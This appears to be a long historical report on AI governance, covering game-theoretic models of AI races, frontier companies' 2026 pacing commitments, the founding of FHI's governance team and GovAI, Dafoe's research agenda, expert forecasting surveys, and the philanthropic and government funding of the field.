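*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. It would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. If they did keep control, the resulting concentration of power could destroy the democracy that the project was meant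 to protect. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, much like Brundage's Stag Hunt. This assumes that both governments are rational and well informed, since a leader who dismisses the risk of losing control may see no reason to hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a big advantage but everyone suffers a disaster if things go wrong, and finds that players race however large the disaster would be. A player who expects the rival to keep racing faces the risk either way, so the size of the disaster gives that player little reason to stop. The result would be different if stopping made the rival more likely to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model of two states to argue that self-interest alone could lead both to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.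 That idea has since become part of a wider debate over treaties.

### Firms that can watch and respond

The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia wrote two papers in 2026 about whether one firm's restraint can bring about another's. The first, *Racing to Ruin*, models two firms that develop AI until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises profits but also the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the time the danger of going further outweighs the proportional gain in profit, calculated as if the rival will advance no further. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

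When each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can make things worse here, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

Firms in the second paper can slow down, pause and start again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. There is no danger until the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety. Profits grow with a firm's own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race ahead of safety:

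- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advancing at g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the race going. Raising g to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

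Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in private while appearing to keep to the agreed pace. With g = 0.5, six months of undetected racing gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive in the middle range of hazards only when racing is detected soon enough.

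This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then choose their level of safety once, without seeing what the others choose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to restraint with restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Thomas Schelling, whom neither Dafoe nor Brundage cited, on its first page as the source for the idea that rivals may restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding disaster.

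### What the companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both were describing a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will too.

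A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to do so if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

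That is close to what the 2013 model predicts for a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities, since the level of safety it can maintain is Δ/e, which shrinks with its lead. If several companies adopted the same rule and none was far ahead, none of them would pause. The match doesn't prove that Anthropic's reasoning was sound, because a company that wanted an excuse to drop a burdensome promise would write the same policy as one that had judged its rivals correctly.

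Calls to slow down soon followed. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

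A company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown in public, and in a Stag Hunt each company would do so whether or not it meant to slow down. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies is more significant. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh discuss embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay before rivals learn about internal models. In their theory, pacing requires a shorter delay at intermediate levels of risk.

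Even perfect evaluators wouldn't be enough if the companies disagreed about the risk. The firms in these models know the hazard, but real companies have to guess it, and one that puts it below the lower cutoff will race however well it can see its rivals. There are also more than two real companies. Critics including Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in front, a concern that a model with two permanent firms can't address. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation adds to this concern, because the largest companies could use it as a safety argument for having fewer competitors.

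## First programmes and research agendas, 2014 to 2018

Stuart Armstrong, lead author on the 2013 race model, was a technical safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). By 2018, the institute had a separate team studying the political questions his model raised, with its own name, director and research agenda.

### From a book to a team

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, began a book about threats to human survival in 2009. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, the chapter on AI kept growing, and Bostrom turned it into *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book is about what a machine far more capable than people might do and whether anyone could control it. In a few chapters, which are more political, Bostrom considers whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage",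 a lead big enough to let it take over the world, and what might happen if several projects advanced together.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers and people from Bostrom's circle together in Puerto Rico. Participants signed an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, with priorities that included law, ethics and economics. Technical safety gained the most at first. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris about a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other at the conference and hadn't known that they both cared about the subject. By January 2017, when the institute held a similar meeting at Asilomar, safety researchers had agendas and the support of leading labs. Several people there remarked that AI strategy was about where safety had been two years earlier. Dafoe said strategy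 had lagged because AI researchers, who were closest to the technology, had seen the problem first.

FHI also hired technical safety researchers before policy researchers. It took on Armstrong and Daniel Dewey for technical safety in 2011 and 2012. Its first policy researchers, including Miles Brundage, arrived around 2016, when its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre started. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, came as a volunteer to do office chores and later wrote about policy for superintelligence.

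Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war. He had followed AI since he was an undergraduate and meant to work on it once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because computers couldn't beat people at Go. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016, Dafoe contacted Bostrom. He started a research group at Yale that year and the Governance of AI Program at FHI the next. He moved to Oxford gradually. When he presented his plans at Stanford in January 2018, he was a research associate at FHI but still an assistant professor at Yale.

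### Why GovAI has three founding dates

GovAI grew out of these groups, and sources date its founding to 2016, 2017 or 2018. GovAI gives 2018 on its website and calls the Yale and Oxford groups its predecessors. But its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says it started "ten years ago", which fits only the Yale group. Sandberg emphasises 2017, when the Oxford programme began and, in his account, the field acquired a name, a plan and a home.

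The change in 2018 was mostly one of name. The group's annual report for that year, GovAI (2018), presents the new name as a sign of growth. The group had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, many of them at other universities. The cover of Dafoe's agenda, from August 2018, carries the new name, but a footnote thanking people at the Governance of AI Program still uses the old one.

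The most useful date for a history of the field is probably 2017, when FHI set up a team specifically for governance. Dafoe had a first draft of the research agenda in July of that year and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Sandberg dates the first research agenda to 2017, but that is the year of the draft.

### The survey of machine-learning researchers

Anyone asking governments to prepare for advanced AI has to say when it might arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of four groups of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace, Salvatier and three colleagues, including Dafoe, ran a larger survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

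The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, or 21%. It ran in May and June 2016 and took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the invitation didn't mention the subject. The team compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. That rules out a large bias from those four characteristics, but not from an interest in the future of AI, which the team couldn't look up.

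Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had required only a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so the new definition could be expected to produce later dates. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

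The average forecast reached a 10% probability after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, or about 2061. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. Forecasts varied little with seniority or citations.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more. The team asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. This should follow almost immediately once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, yet the average forecast was 122 years, 77 years later than for the first question. Respondents who gave years also answered differently from those who gave probabilities, and the team averaged the two because nobody knew which method was more accurate. The answers depended so heavily on how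 the team asked that a reader can't treat 2061 as what the experts believed.

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching the high level. For the long-run effect on humanity, respondents gave median probabilities of 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12% wanted less.

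FHI's researchers used these numbers often. Dafoe cited the survey on the first page of his introduction for a roughly 10% chance of such AI within a decade and 25% within two. He warned in a footnote that the respondents were not experts in forecasting and might be badly calibrated. He was less careful elsewhere, writing that most respondents gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was bad or worse. That figure is the sum of the two published medians, but adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the combined estimates.

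*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported a follow-up survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey. In Grace's further surveys, the date barely moved in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023, after language models had improved quickly. Respondents in 2016 had also forecast that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing that by the end of 2022.

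### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), FHI's best-known policy publication of these years, was about the near future. It began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, a security company, a digital-rights group and a defence think tank, among other places. They spent a year on further research and published the report in February 2018.

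"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered only deliberate harm to others, using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers, though it called these indirect threats important. It forecast that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make the typical attack more precisely targeted and its culprits harder to identify.

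The clearest example in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is from digital security. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or research one victim and write a convincing message, which takes hours of skilled work. If software does the research and writing, the fraudster can send a million convincing messages. In physical security, the report warned of hijacked vehicles and attacks by drones, including swarms too large for people to steer. Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. The report described these dangers as greatest in authoritarian states but said they could also damage public debate in democracies.

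They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the people affected when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

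The main recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) are hard to disagree with, and none would have forced anyone to do anything. The more controversial ideas were in its list of topics for further research. The report suggested that researchers assess risks before publishing in areas of special concern, and that developers might give outsiders controlled access to a system without handing over the system itself. Both ideas conflicted with a strong habit of openness in machine learning. They became practical questions a year later, when OpenAI decided not to release the full version of GPT-2 immediately.

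By GovAI's own count, more than 50 outlets covered the report, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. This coverage shows that the topic had found an audience, but it isn't evidence that any agency changed its plans. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, though anyone deciding how much to restrict research would need at least a guess.

### Dafoe's research agenda

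Unlike the Malicious Use report, Dafoe's 53-page agenda covers nearly every way in which AI might change politics and consists mostly of questions. He warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose".

Dafoe's research agenda opens with a scenario set a year in the future, in which a leading AI lab realises that with a big push it could probably build systems with superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis, or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first, how several modest ones might combine, or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. The lab needs a plan for using the systems, and governments need to avoid a dangerous race. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

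He then described four sources of catastrophic risk:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to remove. Authoritarian governments have often fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and a robot wouldn't refuse.
- **War between great powers.** A state might attack before a rival's new capability was ready, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
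- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Systems whose goals differ from human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss.
- **Erosion of values through competition.** Each competitor might repeatedly give up a little of what it cares about to keep up with the others, until not much was left.

Only the third risk requires AI to do something its owners didn't want. The others could come from AI that works perfectly, such as a dictator's surveillance system. This is the main reason the agenda went beyond technical safety research, and Dafoe complained that researchers had relatively neglected such "systemic" risks in favour of accidents.

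Dafoe was open about concentrating on extreme risks, and said this did not necessarily mean they were likely. He did so partly because his readers were interested in them, but he also argued that people often need to anticipate risks earlier than opportunities, and that markets are less likely to deal with risks. These are decent reasons for somebody to study extreme risks, but they leave open how many people should, a question Dafoe didn't try to answer.

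The agenda divides the work into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to parts of building a city. Research on the *technical landscape* is like finding out how strong steel is and what it costs. Research on *AI politics* is like studying the conflicting aims of residents, developers and businesses. Research on *ideal governance* is like drawing up a master plan they might agree on.

The technical cluster is the longest, at 19 pages. Much of it is about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. One reason to expect sudden progress is what Dafoe called an overhang, a large stock of computing power or data that one new discovery would make useful. In a related example, he told Wiblin and Harris that training a system takes so much more computing power than running it that whoever trained the first general AI might be able to run 10 million copies on the same machines.

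Dafoe also wanted forecasts that people could check, and an appendix sets out what makes a good target. A target Y meant to indicate an important development E should almost always appear when E does and almost never otherwise, so P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1. Forecasters also learn the most from a target when its chance of happening soon is near 50%. The survey's distant dates were poor targets by that standard, though its milestones for the next decade were better.

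The 14 pages on politics range from domestic government to nuclear strategy. Dafoe asked whether countries would protect national AI champions, and whether they would cut taxes to attract AI companies until none could afford to help workers who had lost their jobs. He also asked whether the public might force a government to act. He pointed out that American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and that the Eisenhower administration tried to play the satellite down. Public alarm still led the United States to reorganise its technology policy within months.

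He also raised the possibility that, if close races are the most dangerous kind, a leading lab might make everyone safer by keeping its research private. Doing so would also benefit the lab, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was acting out of prudence or self-interest.

The section on ideal governance is only four pages long, and Dafoe admitted that it was the least developed part. In his Stanford talk he had called this cluster "AI governance". Renaming it let him use that term for the whole field, as most people now do. His best practical argument in this section was that some commitments are worth making early, because people may find it easier to promise to share the wealth from AI while nobody knows who will have it.

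The most detailed work on this cluster was "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote for a volume on the ethics of AI. They asked which considerations should count for more than usual if superintelligence were coming, whatever a person's starting point. They didn't try to describe an ideal society, because people disagree too much about what one would look like. They called this a "vector field" approach because a vector field, in mathematics, gives a direction at every point. For example, if AI made the world enormously rich, supporters of low taxes and supporters of high taxes could both favour more sharing than they normally would, without agreeing on the right amount.

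Their list includes rapid progress, safety, benefits for everyone, continuity with existing arrangements, the ability to decide quickly, and "conditional stabilization", the capacity to lock down dangerous technology if necessary. Dafoe recognised that such a capacity conflicts with freedom and national sovereignty, because it might require extensive surveillance of AI projects or a great concentration of power. The approach doesn't help resolve that conflict, since someone who should care more than usual about both security and liberty still doesn't know what to do when they have to choose between them.

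### Agendas that began with present harms

Other researchers in the same period wrote agendas that started from AI systems already in use. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in *Nature* that there were no agreed methods for studying how such systems affect people over time. Both developed the argument in later work.

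Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) was a roadmap for lawmakers. He grouped the issues under justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of workers. He also considered what governments would need to act, such as their own expertise and laws that don't deter outsiders from testing companies' systems. Calo didn't think AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he worried that disproportionate attention to that idea would distract policymakers from more immediate harms.

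Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. Its report that year covered labour, bias, civil rights, and ethics and governance. The first of its ten recommendations was that public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, health and welfare should stop using "black box" systems that outsiders can't examine. In 2018 the institute proposed that agencies assess and disclose the likely effects of an automated system before adopting it, and give the public a chance to object. Officials could have acted on either proposal within a month, unlike much of Dafoe's agenda.

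A police force that buys face-recognition software raises different concerns under each agenda. Calo's roadmap leads to questions about whether the software works as well on dark skin as on light, and what evidence a wrongly identified suspect can demand. AI Now held that the force shouldn't use the software until outsiders could inspect it. Brundage and colleagues would have looked for ways to fool or hijack it. Dafoe's agenda raises the question of what happens to democracy when a government can identify everyone all the time. These concerns are compatible, but a researcher who starts with one can easily spend a career on it without reaching the rest.

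Dafoe's agenda has very little about courts, liability or how public agencies buy software, and it cites neither Calo's roadmap nor AI Now. Its plainest example of racial bias is Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas until Google removed the label. Dafoe used the case to show that a quick patch won't make more powerful systems safe, and didn't discuss the people in the photographs. Calo and AI Now wrote much less than Dafoe about what a country should do if its rivals ignored the rules, or if AI became far more capable than the systems they were studying.

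Dafoe had two replies to people who doubted that superintelligence was worth worrying about. The first was that society should hold a portfolio of policy investments, putting some effort into any large risk it can't confidently rule out. This doesn't really answer Calo, who objected to disproportionate attention and could have accepted a small share. Dafoe's second, stronger reply was that the AI of 2017, with more data and sensors but no new breakthroughs, might be enough to cause mass unemployment, enable universal surveillance, and detect the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to deter attack. He and Calo were worried about some of the same technology, at least on surveillance and jobs.

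### Which questions grew

Several of Dafoe's questions later became research programmes. He had asked whether AI could help people cooperate by mediating disputes or making promises binding, and this became "cooperative AI", which now has its own foundation. The idea of agreeing in advance to share future wealth led to the windfall clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit to giving away part of any extreme profits. Research on China's AI capabilities began before the agenda came out, with Jeffrey Ding's report of March 2018, and has grown a great deal since.

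The publications listed on GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page also follow the agenda closely. They include studies of what makes a technology strategic, whether attack or defence has the advantage, and where AI researchers want to live, which bears on his question of whether countries such as Canada can keep the talent they pay for. This is weaker evidence of the agenda's influence than it looks, because Dafoe wrote or co-wrote all these papers and ran the centre that produced many of them. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where he may one day face the scenario that opens the agenda.

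GovAI today organises its research around responsible development by companies, regulation, international governance, and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI). International governance was already prominent in the 2018 agenda. Dafoe treated compute there mainly as something to measure, and briefly suggested that states or companies might restrict access to it. The approach to regulation has changed the most. Dafoe discussed it largely as something an alarmed public might demand, and he worried that it would be "overly reactive". GovAI now studies how governments can use regulation to make AI developers behave responsibly, which is much closer to the kind of question Calo asked in 2017.

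## Who paid for the research, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, only a handful of donors funded any work on the risks of advanced AI. Most groups in the field relied on grants, including GovAI, Dafoe's team at Oxford, which in 2018 acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. By 2026 Open Philanthropy, under its new name, expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work in a single year, though how much of that counts as governance depends on how the term is defined.

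### Musk's gift and the first competition

In January 2015, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, 2015). The institute put about $6 million of it into an open competition. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a founder of Anthropic. They concluded that the institute would have to turn good proposals away, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015).

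Open Philanthropy's grant also made it easier to fund short projects. The institute had to distribute Musk's gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year project left money in the later years that it couldn't easily spend. Many applicants helped by agreeing to spread their work over a longer period.

Most of the winners worked on technical questions. The exceptions included a study of AI's economic effects, another on human control of weapons, and a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. CIO's *Elon Musk to fund 37 projects that aim to keep AI "beneficial"* (2015) reported that the centre's share was $1.5 million, donated by Open Philanthropy. That can't be quite right, because Open Philanthropy gave less than that in total and said its grant paid for extra proposals.

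Some awards were tiny. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, got $49,310 from the institute and $8,700 from FHI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers during that period.

The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners.

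### Open Philanthropy's larger grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants meant at least partly to help AI governance, including grants for Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at FHI in 2018. The table lists some of its main grants to organisations that worked on governance, several of which also did other work.

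| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.186 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| FHI | 2018 | £13.3 million |
| CSET, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| CSET, Georgetown | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET, Georgetown | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million |
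| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2.8 million |

CSET received about $102 million in all. Open Philanthropy explained its first grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, arguing that governments would soon face more demands to act on AI and would need good advice. It also worried that American security officials confused technological superiority with security, when a race for superiority might make accidents and escalation more likely.

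Open Philanthropy's case for supporting the centre rested largely on Jason Matheny, its first director, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that the centre might bring about regulation too early by drawing attention to AI. It had raised nearly the same concern about the 2015 competition.

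Matheny did leave and later became president of RAND. The gifts to RAND in the table total $27 million, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the first, which paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he spent the second on a wider range of work, including RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy gave the $6 million after July 2024, and Matheny put it into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

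GovAI has needed much less money. By July 2022, a year after it left Oxford, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a grant for research and for training newcomers, which came a month after another grant.

### Why research and people came before policies

Open Philanthropy called its method "hits-based giving". It resembles venture capital, where investors accept that most companies will fail because one great success can pay for all the failures. A funder using this method can support a think tank that will probably change nothing, as long as the small chance of changing something important is worth the money.

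Luke Muehlhauser explained in a footnote to his 2020 account why this works less well for policy. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, because there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. Success is as likely as before, but the expected value is

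0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000.

A grant with an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of success would also be worth 20 units. So in this example, a 20% chance of backfiring lowers the expected value as much as halving the chance of success. The result also depends heavily on the chance of harm, which nobody knows well. If it is 30%, the expected value falls to 10 units, and at 40% it is zero.

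Muehlhauser wrote that he faced this uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm more often in governance than in technical alignment research. He had no settled list of policy goals worth pursuing because his expectations about their effects were still changing. Research might show which goals were good. Training advisers is also less risky than campaigning for a particular law, because an adviser can change her mind more easily than a legislature can.

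In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen gave a similar account of the early years. They added that Open Philanthropy had let grantees follow their own judgment, and that many grantees disagreed with each other. One grantee found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, another grantee, found in a paper that current models didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

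Grants to institutions can also backfire, as critics say Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI did. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The critics think the money helped OpenAI grow and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little sooner, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. These two defences are in some tension, since a company that could easily replace a donor had little reason to listen to one. But critics can't show that OpenAI would have grown more slowly without the grant, so it is still uncertain whether the grant did more good than harm.

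Open Philanthropy became more willing to back particular policies after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Campos and Schiff describe a broad shift among funders of this kind from technical research towards policy. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had many tools they "can and should use right now". Their examples of valuable work, only some of which they had funded, included proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53. They remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, covered governance projects in policy, law and international coordination, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year.

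### Jaan Tallinn and the FTX Future Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, was a second steady donor to the field. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's yearly grants rose from about $5 million in 2020 to a peak of about $42 million in 2023, and came to about $35 million in 2025. Those totals cover everything the fund supports, much of which isn't governance. GovAI had received a little over $600,000 from the fund by mid-2022.

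Tallinn is more willing than Open Philanthropy was to name the policies he wants. His priorities include certification for data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Any of these could turn out to do more harm than good, so he is presumably more confident than Open Philanthropy was that they would help, or more afraid of what will happen without them.

A third donor, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in February 2022 and was gone by the end of the year. It gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. By August the fund had made about $18.7 million in identifiable grants for AI safety, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. A broader estimate of its AI safety spending is about $32 million. The fund's total of about $160 million, sometimes compared with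 these figures, covered all its causes, so the difference doesn't show how much AI money it promised and never paid.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, new grants stopped at once and some recipients had to give money back. The people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover its earlier payments, including gifts to people who did nothing wrong, to repay its creditors. A researcher who had left a job for a two-year grant could lose the second year's money and have to return part of the first year's.

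The sum was not enormous by the standards of Open Philanthropy, the main funder, which gave RAND, a large think tank, $16 million the next year. But that grant did not help small projects that had just lost their only backer, and the collapse made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Foundations, companies and governments

Other donors became interested in AI through concerns that had little to do with effective altruism. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, whose backers included the Hewlett Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, supported work on how AI affects the public. It also gave $250,000 to a project that GovAI ran with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. This was nearly as much as the $276,000 GovAI received from the Future of Life Institute around the same time, so the fund mattered to GovAI despite their different outlooks.

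The MacArthur and Ford foundations, which had earlier paid for nuclear policy research, have mostly funded AI work through their programmes on civil rights, democracy and public interest technology. Their grantees' work is therefore closer to that of Ryan Calo and AI Now than to Dafoe's. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million in 2025 for academic research on AI safety, but it spends more of its AI money on making the technology useful than on safety.

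Donors have also paid to study what governments should do if AI takes people's jobs. Sam Altman helped raise $60 million for an experiment with unconditional cash, and gave $14 million of it himself, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The experiment followed 3,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois for three years. About a third of them received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The $60 million was more than Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET, but few lists of AI governance funding would include it.

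Governments became major funders in 2023. Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Canada later budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia budgeted A$29.9 million over four. ARIA, a British research agency, put £59 million into a programme on technical safeguards. These sums are comparable to the philanthropic funding of the same years, but state institutes spend much of their money on their own staff and tests, and an independent scholar who wants to study treaties can't apply for most of it.

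### New money in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and already more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that most of the outside money went to global health, so the change did not immediately make AI research less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz.

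Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

Spending then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The funder committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious new safety organisations, which suggests it was running short of existing ones to fund.

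Both AI and global health gained funding. In November, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in global health (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). They sped up their giving partly because they expected other funders to give much more in the coming years.

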